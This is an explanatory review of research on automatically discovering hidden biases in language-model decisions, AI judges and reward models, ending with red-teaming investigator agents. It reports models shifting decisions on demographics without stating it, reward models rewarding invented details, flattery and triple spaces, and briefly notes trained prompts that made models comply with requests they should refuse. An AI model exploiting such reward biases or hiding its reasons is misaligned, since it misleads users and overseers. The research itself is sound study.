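Here t is the share of the available inputs used so far, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. z is the number of standard deviations a result must be from zero to pass at the end, about 3.4 for a threshold of 0.0006. Halfway through the inputs, √t is 0.71, so a test stops early only if the effect is clear enough to reach 4.9 standard deviations, which corresponds to a p-value of about one in a million.

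A second rule drops candidates that are very unlikely to reach significance. Once a candidate has at least 25 flips, the program simulates the remaining data to estimate that chance, and drops the candidate if it is below 1%. For example, the rule dropped whether an applicant's résumé lists pronouns, which had shifted approvals by only 1.6 points.

Candidates that reached the end were tested on 766 to 2,500 pairs. The study cost about $5,000 in model usage, or $97 per finding, and most of that paid for the target models' answers. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that it would have cost about $7,500 without early stopping.

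### Dropping features that the model cites

The program checks twice for features that the target model openly gives as reasons, and removes them. Before testing, it reads the model's reasoning on the unedited inputs and drops any feature that the model cites in more than 30% of its responses. During testing, it applies the same limit to the pairs whose decision flipped. For Claude Sonnet 4 on loans, the first check removed 68 of 152 candidates and the second removed 59. Another 22 did not reach significance, which left three findings.

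These checks remove some of the largest effects. When a résumé gave an address in the employer's city instead of a distant country, approvals rose by 20 points, but the program excluded this because the model always discussed location. In a follow-up test, fluent English raised hiring approvals by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses. Employers may reasonably consider location and English, but the program would also drop a plainly irrelevant feature if the model cited it often enough. Looking for all spurious features, not only the unstated ones, would require turning the checks off and judging a much longer list.

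Citation rates are also hard to interpret, because the feature does not cause every flip. In the illustrative example, suppose that 132 flips in each direction are random and that the feature caused the other 92. A model that cited the feature in all 92 would still have cited it in only 26% of all flips. That is below the limit, so the program would report an unstated influence. Random flips are not a plausible explanation for the lowest rates, such as Gemma 3 27B citing an application's tone in only 2.4% of flips. They are harder to rule out as the explanation for Claude Sonnet 4, which cited religion in 12.4% of flips.

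The program can also wrongly treat an influence as stated. GPT-5-mini, which checked the reasoning, agreed with two human annotators on 84 of 100 samples, and its mistakes more often involved marking a citation where the annotators found none. The formal definition also counts a dismissal as a citation. A model could note an applicant's heritage, call it irrelevant and still be influenced by it, and the program would treat that influence as stated.

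### What the search found in seven models

The target models, all from 2025, were Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team and Claude Sonnet 4. The table lists the features that raised approvals, how many models each one affected, and the range of effect sizes in percentage points. A dash means the program reported no unstated influence, which can also happen when models cite the feature openly.

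| Feature | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religion | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
| Fluent Spanish | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |
| Good English | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
| Formal tone | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |

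In the six models other than Grok, all 22 gender findings favoured women, and all 21 findings on race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority. These 43 results are not independent, because the program often tests several versions of the same idea, such as changing a first name, swapping pronouns or adding the word "male" to a job title, and reports each one separately. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women in hiring counts four times.

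In one example of such a preference, a loan applicant was a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, writing that the income was inconsistent with the job and raising the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan and described the same income as strong. Over 1,490 pairs of applications, changing the stated ethnicity shifted approvals by 6 points, and the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision changed. Real loan applications rarely state ethnicity this way, and few janitors earn that much, so the effect in actual lending could be quite different in size.

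Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, so that models trained to avoid disadvantaging minorities now favour them, but they have no direct evidence for this. A good test would compare the same model before and after that training. The direction of the bias could also come partly from the data. All the résumés were for the same software engineering job, so it's unclear from this study whether the preference for women would also appear in nursing applications.

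The effects of language and tone are a better test of the method's promise because nobody had listed them beforehand. The program tested for English proficiency by adding grammatical errors to an application while keeping the financial details the same, and for tone by making the text casual. In one pair of applications, a man with a good credit score wanted to borrow $73,937 for a holiday. Gemma 3 27B described the purpose as a significant red flag when he wrote casually, but described the risk as well within acceptable limits when he wrote formally.

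Spanish is a less clear case. QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke it, although the job description didn't ask for any language. But some of the edits also added real qualifications, such as experience in bilingual education or technical translation. To see whether any second language would have the same effect, Arcuschin and colleagues tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 pairs for each combination of language and model. Spanish raised approvals by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. Mandarin raised them by 5.5 points on one model and by at most 2.5 on the others. The researchers read this as a sign that the models react partly to the ethnic or cultural associations of Spanish. However, none of these results remained significant after correction, and QwQ-32B was not among the four models, so the reason for its preference is still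 unknown.

The new findings did not carry over well to other tasks. Formal tone had no significant effect in hiring, and Spanish had none in lending or admissions on the models tested. An audit of one task may therefore reveal little about another, even for the same model.

Grok 4.1 Fast referred to demographics more openly than the other models. It cited the applicant's race in 67.5% of its responses to unedited university applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It inferred race from names and sometimes counted likely minority status in an applicant's favour as a source of diversity. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted the applicant's background and then called it irrelevant.

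The program reported 30 features for at least one other model, but only three of them for Grok. It left out ten because Grok openly cited them, and the other 17 because their effects were not statistically significant. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the underlying biases in admissions still exist in Grok, but they did not measure this for most of the candidate features, because the first citation check removed 87% of them before the program had compared any edited applications.

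### Limits of the findings

The program can test only features on o3's list. A single model generates this list from 30 inputs, so it is unlikely to include anything absent from those inputs. Ordinary medical cases, for instance, would probably not lead o3 to propose drug ads. People can add their own candidates, and Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a program could also refine its proposals over several rounds. In their study, 647 proposals led to 52 findings, all of which concern gender, race or religion, Spanish, English proficiency or formal tone. The citation checks are partly responsible for this narrow range.

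The tasks were also convenient because every answer was yes or no. The method could in principle compare longer answers if a program scored their quality or counted how often they mention something. The flip counts would then also depend on that scoring.

The sizes of the effects are less certain than their existence. Only 35 of the 52 findings (67%) have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. GPT-4.1's preference for women in lending, for example, is 1.7 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 4.2. An interval can include zero even when the significance test finds an effect, because only the test uses the pairing between the two versions of each application. The interval formula treats them as separate groups of applicants. In the illustrative example, a paired calculation gives an interval of 2.2 to 5.2 points, while the unpaired formula gives one almost twice as wide, about 0.9 to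 6.5, if the approval rate is near 50%. The 17 intervals that include zero are therefore a weaker objection than they seem, and paired intervals would have been more informative.

The strict thresholds also make small biases easier to miss. If a fifth of the pairs flip, a test with 1,600 pairs and a threshold of 0.001 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 points, but the average effect found was only 3.4 points. The program has probably missed other biases of similar size, especially where flips were common.

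The effect sizes that Arcuschin and colleagues report are more likely to be too high than too low, because an effect enlarged by chance is more likely to pass their strict thresholds. They call the sizes lower bounds because the thresholds suppress borderline findings, but that mainly reduces the number of findings. Retesting the confirmed features on fresh inputs would give a fairer estimate. The researchers did check the program in other ways, including repeated runs and deliberately planted biases.

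### Candidate biases written as code

The features in this search are descriptions in ordinary language, so a model has to decide what counts as "formal". *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this by having a language model write each candidate feature as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The method is for text classifiers trained on a known dataset. Its main targets were BERT and RoBERTa, two small models that predate chatbots, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

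One coded rule checks whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "no", "never" or "didn't", and another checks whether it has more than one and a half times as many words as the first. Such rules take little compute to run on a whole dataset and always give the same result. A language model applies them less reliably. In a test by Ravuru and Srivastava, Qwen3-32B agreed with the code on 94% of judgements about whether a feature was present, but on only 85% when the feature combined several conditions.

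The method goes from proposals to confirmed features in five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns together with the code for each. On the sentence task this produced 625 candidates.
2. Qwen3-32B checks whether the code does what the description promises, and GPT-4o rewrites it where it doesn't. The program also merges duplicates, including similar rules that are true for much the same examples. This left 172 rules.
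3. A statistical test looks for rules associated with a particular label, and the association has to appear again in data held back for this purpose. The program ranks the surviving rules by the strength of the association and by how widely and how accurately they predict the label, then keeps the best ten.
4. The program looks at examples where the rule is true but its associated label is wrong. If the classifier chooses that label unusually often, it may be relying on the pattern.
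5. GPT-4o edits the text until the rule becomes false, while Qwen3-32B checks that the right answer has stayed the same. The feature is confirmed if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

The third step uses the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, a less strict alternative to the Bonferroni correction. It limits the expected share of accepted findings that are false, so it lets through a few errors but misses fewer real patterns. This is reasonable for a step that only selects candidates for further tests.

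The edits in the last step are necessary because the classifier may not use a pattern that appears in the data. In Ravuru and Srivastava's clearest example, words such as "excellent" were strongly associated with positive labels on film reviews, but removing them while keeping the review's sentiment changed BERT's predictions by less than a percentage point on average. The classifier was apparently responding to the opinion, as it should.

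Their other example is weaker. On the sentence task, the rule with the strongest association was true when the first sentence contained a word like "always" and the second a word like "never". The rule failed the final test on both classifiers, which they present as evidence that classifiers don't necessarily use a strongly associated rule. But the average drop was 7.4 points, more than for two rules that passed on BERT, and with only 27 pairs the test could easily have missed a real effect.

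Writing features as code makes them exact but rules out many interesting ones. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't find shortcuts that depend on meaning, topic or style. It could count exclamation marks, for example, but would have no good way to propose "formal tone". It also needs the classifier's probabilities and labelled training data, which is normally unavailable for a commercial chatbot, whereas the method of Arcuschin and colleagues needs only inputs and answers.

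Both methods rely on a language model to change one thing at a time. A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits that Qwen3-32B accepted and found that 94 kept the right answer. But an edit that keeps the right answer can still change several features at once. When several rules are true for the same text, GPT-4o usually removes all the patterns together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes.

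Code can't determine whether a feature is irrelevant either. In a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of a toxic label by 67 points. The method lists this pattern as a shortcut, although most moderators would count an insult as evidence of toxicity.

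## How are the flaws of AI judges and reward models found?

An *AI judge* is a language model that decides which of several model answers is best, and a *reward model* gives each answer a score. In both cases the answer is part of the prompt, so its length, tone and layout are prompt features that can sway the result.

Many benchmarks use AI judges, so a judge that favours long answers will rank wordy models too high. A reward model's errors can also pass into every model that developers train against it, as happened with the demographic differences that Demir and colleagues observed.

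It is also harder to tell which influences are wrong. An applicant's religion should not affect a loan decision, but a numbered list may improve a cooking guide and make a condolence letter worse. A search therefore needs a standard for deciding when a preference is a flaw, and the main methods use different standards.

### Twelve biases from 2024

The oldest approach is to edit an answer in a way that should not affect its quality and see whether the verdict changes. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested for twelve biases this way. Ten concern the answer or what the judge is told about it: its position, its length, its emotional tone, a fake citation, faulty reasoning behind a correct result, a famous model's name, the supposed opinion of a majority, the author's identity, an irrelevant remark about the author, or a statement that the answer has been refined.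 The other two are a judge's preference for its own answers and the effect of telling it to reason step by step.

They also had each judge assess the unedited answers again, which shows how many changes in verdict are noise. The table covers four of the six judges and gives the share of verdicts that changed. The first two columns come from maths and science questions, and the other three from a more varied set.

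| Judge | Repeat, no edit | Emotional tone | Repeat, no edit | Fake citation | Answers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 19.6% | 9.4% | 33.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1.0% | 34.7% | 14.4% | 15.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 30.1% | 7.5% | 21.3% | 22.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.1% | 34.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 16.8% |

Fake citations changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts hardly more often than asking it the same question twice did. Without the repeat runs, the model would seem to have a problem with fake citations. For every judge, the effect of emotional tone is far larger than the variation between repeat runs.

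Newer judges have the same problems. In November 2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev* ran four of the 2024 test sets on judges that were then current. Fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every judge that writes out its answer, including Anthropic's Opus with reasoning turned on. When an answer was rewritten to sound angry, GPT-5.6 without reasoning kept only 9% of its verdicts, presumably because it switched away from the angry answer. The result held on the rewrites that the researchers had audited, so faulty edits are an unlikely cause. Whether this sensitivity to anger is a flaw depends on the judge's task, because anger doesn't affect whether a sum is correct but may well make an answer less helpful.

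Warning a judge about biases can help. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) found that three leading models, when warned or given a chance to correct themselves, matched or beat models specially trained to detect bias, at least on factual questions. But a specific warning can cover only biases that are already known.

### A reward model against a stronger judge

Researchers have also used hand-made lists to find flaws in reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that five strong reward models still had biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence, and also reacted to the style of particular models and the order of answers.

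Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, removed the list. They define an attribute as any describable property of an answer and call it a bias if the reward model likes it and a stronger AI judge dislikes it. For a question x, let y₊ and y₋ be two versions of an answer, with and without attribute A, and let r be the reward model's score. Then

R(A) = the average of r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋),

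J(A) = the share of pairs in which the judge prefers y₊, counting a tie as half.

A is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 ranking of reward models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, used as a stand-in for human opinion.

Skywork-V2-8B is a *Bradley–Terry* model, so if two answers differ by d points, the estimated probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + e^−d). A lead of 1 point corresponds to 73%, and 2.5 points to 92%.

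The definition automates part of the normative judgement that Arcuschin and colleagues left to a later audit, but it also prevents the search from finding a flaw that both models share. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favoured a certain kind of padding, the padding would not count as a bias. A harmless attribute that the judge disfavours would count, so the researchers removed such cases by hand at the end.

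The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as how-to guides, medical advice and conspiracy theories:

1. Language models write questions on the topic, and six open models of various sizes answer them. The reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to the same question, with their scores, and proposes attributes that might explain the differences. The program reverses the scores, so the model believes it is explaining why some answers are bad. This steers it towards undesirable attributes. It doesn't know that the task concerns reward models, because it might then just repeat biases from the published literature.
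3. GPT-5-mini edits answers to add each attribute while changing as little else as possible. The program measures R(A) and J(A) on the resulting pairs.
4. The program keeps the candidates closest to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. An attribute can survive because the reward model likes it a lot or because the judge strongly dislikes it.
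5. A language model proposes four variations of each survivor, and the program returns to step 3. The main runs had five rounds.
6. The remaining candidates go through a stricter test on new questions, with edits by three models from different companies: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

The three editors are a safeguard against side effects, because models from different companies are less likely to make the same unintended change.

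To check whether repeated rounds help, the researchers compared this five-round search with a flat one that proposes all its candidates at once and keeps the best (*best-of-N* search). Both tested 320 candidates per topic. The five-round search found more and stronger biases than a three-round version, which in turn did better than the flat search. The researchers describe this as evidence, not a firm conclusion, because they ran each version only once and only six topics produced any results.

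### Ten confirmed biases

Seventeen candidates, from seven of the 20 topics, reached the final test on unseen questions, and ten passed. The table shows the range of results across the three editors.

| Topic | Attribute of the answer | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented events | Quotes a named official or agency without a source | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8–18% |
| The AI's consciousness | Explains terms in brackets | +1.5 to +2.2 | 26–39% |
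| The AI's consciousness | Says the AI keeps learning from interactions | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11–12% |
| Political opinions | Opens by declaring itself objective | +1.2 to +1.3 | 36–41% |
| Political opinions | Puts three spaces between words | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praises the user's vigilance as responsible scepticism | +0.2 to +1.1 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17–26% |
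| Conspiracy theories | Encourages gathering evidence | −0.2 to +2.1 | 11–55% |
| Unethical behaviour | Adds a checklist for reporting the behaviour | +0.6 to +2.1 | 12–33% |
| Unethical behaviour | Describes mistakes that get people caught | +0.1 to +1.9 | 21–57% |

The triple spaces are the strangest result. They came from a chain of guesses that began with a typing error in one of the sampled answers:

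| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, so neither was a bias. A search that kept only attributes that raised the reward would have dropped this line of candidates before it reached the spaces.

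Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The spaces raised the reward on eleven, most of all for conspiracy theories (+2.4) and the AI's consciousness (+2.3). They lowered it on seven, including Python debugging (−2.2) and workplace emails (−3.7), and had no clear effect on the other two. The average over the 20 topics is only about +0.07, so a search over a general mix of questions would probably have missed this bias. This is a good argument for searching topic by topic. The effects of more ordinary features also vary by topic. Lists had no measurable effect on a broad mix of questions (+0.02) but raised the reward by 2.3 points in how-to guides.

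The unsourced quotation pointed to a broader problem. The questions in that topic ask about things that never happened or that the model can't know, such as whether a game update had secretly let PlayStation 5 and PC users play together. In one sampled answer, the model said it couldn't verify this. The edited version added an invented statement from the game's developer. Across such pairs, the edited answers scored higher on average. Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model favored other kinds of invented detail too, so they wrote a broader attribute by hand, covering specific false details that are not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.5 points, but the judge preferred the answers containing them in only 16% of pairs. They suggest that the reward model's preference could help explain why training on ratings makes models more convincing without making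 them more accurate.

### How firm are the ten?

Using three editors helped rule out candidates whose effect depended on the editor. Long, multi-sentence bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos raised the reward by 6.4 points when GPT-5-mini made the edits, but by only 0.3 and 1.0 points with the other two. With GPT-5-mini alone, this would have looked like the largest bias in the study. The search had used only GPT-5-mini to pick its candidates, so it favoured attributes that happened to work with that model's way of editing.

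Two of the ten confirmed biases are weaker than the rest. The statistical test requires an effect with at least two of the three editors, but it checks the reward and the judge separately, so a bias can pass even if only one editor's edits show both effects. This happened with encouragement to gather evidence. When GPT-5-mini added it, the reward rose and the judge disfavored the edit. When Claude Haiku 4.5 added it, only the reward rose, and when Grok 4.1 Fast added it, the judge disfavored the edit but the reward did not rise. The same is true of the other weak bias, which concerns the mistakes that get people caught.

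Many of the unedited answers were also very short. Questions about conspiracy theories often got little more than "I can't help with that." Adding a sentence about mental health support makes such a reply longer and less abrupt, and a reward model might score almost any polite addition higher. The instruction to keep the length about the same has little effect when the original has five words. Adding an unrelated but courteous sentence to the same replies would show how much the content matters. The triple spaces don't have this problem, since they add no words.

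People could also disagree with the judge's negative assessment, since J(A) measures one model's judgment. Some would welcome a suggestion to seek support if a topic is causing distress, while others would find it condescending in reply to a question about the moon landing.

A bias in a reward model does not always reach the models trained on it. Training reinforces what a model already writes at least occasionally, so a bias toward putting three spaces between words would probably not spread, because hardly any model writes that way. A bias toward invented details is a more realistic danger because language models already produce them.

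### A judge's explanations of its own mistakes

Researchers can test a judge without a second model's opinion by using questions with a known right answer. If an edit to a wrong answer makes the judge choose it more often, and the answer is still wrong after the edit, the edit has misled the judge. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) bases its search on this idea.

It starts from seven known biases, all of which are in the 2024 catalogue: length, position, authority, emotional tone, famous model names, overlooked fallacies and claims of refinement. A larger model, which they call the teacher (Qwen2.5-72B), does most of the work:

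1. The teacher takes pairs of a good and a bad answer from an existing dataset and rewrites each bad answer to appeal to one of the known biases.
2. The judge under test compares the answers and explains its choice. The program keeps the cases where it chose the bad one.
3. The judge then explains its mistaken choice in more depth. The idea is that defending an error draws out more of the thinking behind it.
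4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases it sees in them and merges those that are alike.
5. To test a new bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list, and the next round starts from the longer list.

Judges often give reasons that had little to do with their decision, but this is less of a problem for BiasScope because it uses the explanations only to get ideas, and the test in step 5 does not depend on them. The deeper explanations in step 3 added little, raising the number of biases from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another.

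Lai and colleagues ran up to four rounds on seven small open models. The last column is each judge's average error rate over all the biases found for it.

| Judge | Biases found | Error on JudgeBench | Error with biased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
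| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The average rise is 6.9 percentage points. Errors on maths questions rose most, by 11.1 points, although the judges had been best at those.

### What the acceptance rule lets through

BiasScope accepts a bias if the error rate rises at all, without testing whether the rise is statistically significant. Suppose a rewrite changed the judge's verdict on a fifth of the 620 pairs, with each change equally likely to correct an error or introduce one. The change in the error rate would then have a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points from chance alone, and a bias with no effect would pass almost half the time.

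The detailed results for Qwen3-8B show that this is a real concern. Its error rate on the unedited pairs was 36.7% in the first round. The rate rose to 37.1% with "moral licensing" and 37.5% with "stereotype bias", differences of about three and five pairs, and BiasScope accepted both as biases. But the error rate on the unedited pairs was 36.6% in the second round and 37.1% in the third, so "moral licensing" had no more effect than running the test again.

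The other twelve raised the error rate by 3.8 to 10.1 points, which is harder to dismiss. Under the same assumption about changed verdicts, a Bonferroni correction for fourteen tests would require a rise of a little over 5 points. Eight of the fourteen meet that threshold, including length bias, which was on the list from the start. The average rise of 6.9 points is probably too high as well, because Lai and colleagues calculated it on the same JudgeBench pairs they had used to select the biases.

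A significance test would not show what caused the rise. A teacher that rewrites a wrong answer may make it more persuasive whatever bias it targets. Having the teacher rewrite the answers without targeting a bias would measure this effect. Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first was that the rewrites turned wrong answers into right ones, but this was rare (the share of pairs with matching answers went from 6.6% to 8.5%). The second, length, was a bigger problem. On a different dataset, the rewrites raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but it was only 27.9% when the rewrites were cut to the original length. Mistral's error rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, and was 36.1% with the cut rewrites. The researchers fairly conclude that length is not the whole cause, but most of the rise disappeared. Cutting an answer short also damages it, so the share due to length is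 uncertain.

The number of biases found is weak evidence about a judge. The count for Llama fell from 29 to 9 when GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher. The most biases were found for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was close to guessing even before the rewrites. Its listed biases include preferences for both simple and complex explanations, and for both novelty and familiarity. Opposite preferences can each hold in different situations, but the teacher may also have been trying to explain random choices.

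Lai and colleagues also tried starting from five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes. A single round on three judges found almost only biases about style and reasoning, which they took as a sign that judges are largely unaffected by social biases. This evidence is thin because the datasets consist mostly of questions where nobody's gender or race comes up. Ye and colleagues also found that stating an author's identity changed some judges' verdicts.

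### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues used the same rewrites to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. The teacher wrote ten biased versions of each of the 620 pairs, using biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen3-32B judged all 6,200 versions with the answers in both orders, and the researchers kept the 1,341 on which it was wrong both times. Human reviewers then removed 163 in which the two answers agreed, leaving 1,178.

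| Judge | Error on JudgeBench | Error on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The average rise of 25.9 points shows that rewrites that fool one model often fool others, including models much larger than the one in which the biases were found. It does not measure how often biased answers fool judges in general, because the set contains only pairs that had already fooled Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B might have got some of these questions wrong without any rewriting, and other models may find them hard too. Testing the five judges on the original versions of the questions would separate the effect of the bias from the difficulty of the questions.

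### Does training on discovered biases remove them?

To make judges less easily swayed by biased wrong answers, Lai and colleagues trained two of them on such answers, marked as wrong. They measured the errors on RewardBench, the dataset they had used to discover the biases. Error rates fell by about one point, from 14.3% to 13.3% for Mistral and from 21.5% to 20.3% for Llama. Training on ordinary preference data raised them to 20.6% and 23.2%, so the biased examples clearly improved the training data. However, Mistral made more errors on safety questions than it had before training.

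In September 2026, He, Wu and colleagues made a more thorough attempt with reward models in *RewardExplainer*. They first trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. Each explanation briefly describes something the higher-scoring answer does. The program tests it by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Explanations that pass both tests become good examples for training the explainer, and ones that fail become bad examples.

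One question in the data was why cattle can fly. One answer scored 7.1 and another 0.3, and the proposed explanation was that the higher-scoring answer began with a direct reply. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring answer raised its score to 3.0, and moving the direct reply to the end of the higher-scoring answer lowered its score to 5.8.

With the smallest explainer, this training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32% to 48% for one reward model. GPT-4o reached 36% without special training. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the tests count any change in the right direction, however small. About a quarter of explanations would pass both tests if scores moved up or down at random after each edit.

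Answering directly is a virtue, so a confirmed explanation is not yet a bias. He and colleagues used human preferences to tell the two apart. They took 50 pairs of answers and kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with people about which answer was better. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered the results. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this left six:

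- padding that repeats the same content
- polished or prestigious language
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- adding related topics that nobody asked about
- more decisive wording than the content justifies
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

This standard doesn't rely on a judge's taste, but a wrong explanation can still meet it. A reward model can disagree with people about a pair for one reason while the explanation describes a different one.

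To correct the biases, the researchers had GPT-4o add them to answers that people had rejected, then trained each reward model to keep preferring the answer that people had chosen. Half of the training data was ordinary preference data. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on the same total amount of data, all of it ordinary preference data. The table gives the accuracy on two benchmarks of reward-model flaws.

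| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary data only | With bias examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
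| Skywork-V2-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

On RewardHackBench, more than half of each gain came from ordinary data. The bias examples added another 2.5 to 3 points for the first two models, and 4 to 5 points on JudgeBiasBench. For the Skywork model, which started out strongest, they added less than half a point. General ability on JudgeBench changed by less than two points in either direction.

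The training made two of the three reward models more robust on outside tests. He and colleagues did not measure the six biases again after the training, so it is unknown whether RM-Mistral-7B still rewards padding or overly decisive wording as much as before. They could have checked by using the retrained model to score the same edits that had confirmed each bias.

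## Can an AI agent work back from a bad answer to its cause?

Most of the methods so far start with a prompt or a feature and look for changes in the answer. A safety team often starts instead with a bad answer that a model has given, or that the team fears it might give, and wants to know what in a prompt would cause it. *Red teaming*, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave, also starts with the behaviour, and AI agents now do much of it. They have become good at finding prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. Finding out which part of a prompt is responsible takes further experiments. Agents can run those too, but so far mainly for behaviours that occur often and that a single edit can remove.

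### Training a model to write the prompt

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, treat red teaming as running a language model backwards. They fix the response y and look for

the x that maximises p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the target model answers prompt x with y. A separate search for every y would be slow, so they trained a second model, the *investigator*, to write a suitable prompt for any y. The training has three stages:

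1. **Supervised learning.** The target model answers a large number of ordinary prompts. The researchers then swap prompts and responses, so that the investigator learns to predict the prompt from the response. Its prompts are now usually on the right topic, but they don't reliably produce the response.
2. **Preference optimisation.** The investigator writes several prompts for the same response. The program compares them in pairs and trains the investigator to prefer the prompt that makes the response more likely.
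3. **A diversity objective.** Preference optimisation tends to settle on one trick, such as telling the target model to repeat the text. The researchers therefore train further investigators with the reward log p(y | x) − λ log p_prev(x | y). Here p_prev(x | y) is the probability that the earlier investigators would have written x, and λ sets how heavily the reward penalises old ideas.

Suppose the response is "over the lazy dog". A prompt can produce it by asking the model to repeat those words, which relies on the model following an instruction. A prompt can also produce it by supplying the start of the sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps", which relies on the model's memory of a familiar sentence.

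For behaviours with no exact wording, the researchers write a description of what the response must contain. One model writes a response that fits the description, and the investigator then looks for a prompt that produces that response. Going straight from the description to a prompt worked much worse.

Li and colleagues used this version to look for *hallucinations*, false statements presented as fact. They took 3,600 wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, support each one. They counted a success for an answer if any of 25 prompts worked.

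| Investigator | Prompts per wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 25 | 81.7% |
| With preference optimisation | 25 | 83.7% |
| With the diversity objective, all rounds combined | 25 | 85.2% |
| Three rounds, 25 prompts from each | 75 | 93% |

Supervised learning accounts for most of the result, and the two later stages together add only 3.5 points. Some of the rise to 93% must come from having three times as many attempts.

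The success rate is also a poor guide to how often the model misleads people in ordinary use. One wrong answer was that a vampire's bite turns you into a vampire. The successful prompt was a first-person account of somebody changing after a bite, and the model continued the story. Few readers would call that a hallucination. A better example of a misleading answer involves the belief that red angers bulls. The investigator asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, without mentioning red, and the model replied that the cape's colour helps make the bull charge.

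The same training produced prompts that made the target model comply with requests it should refuse, and some of these prompts also worked on larger models from other companies.

### Rare behaviours and realistic prompts

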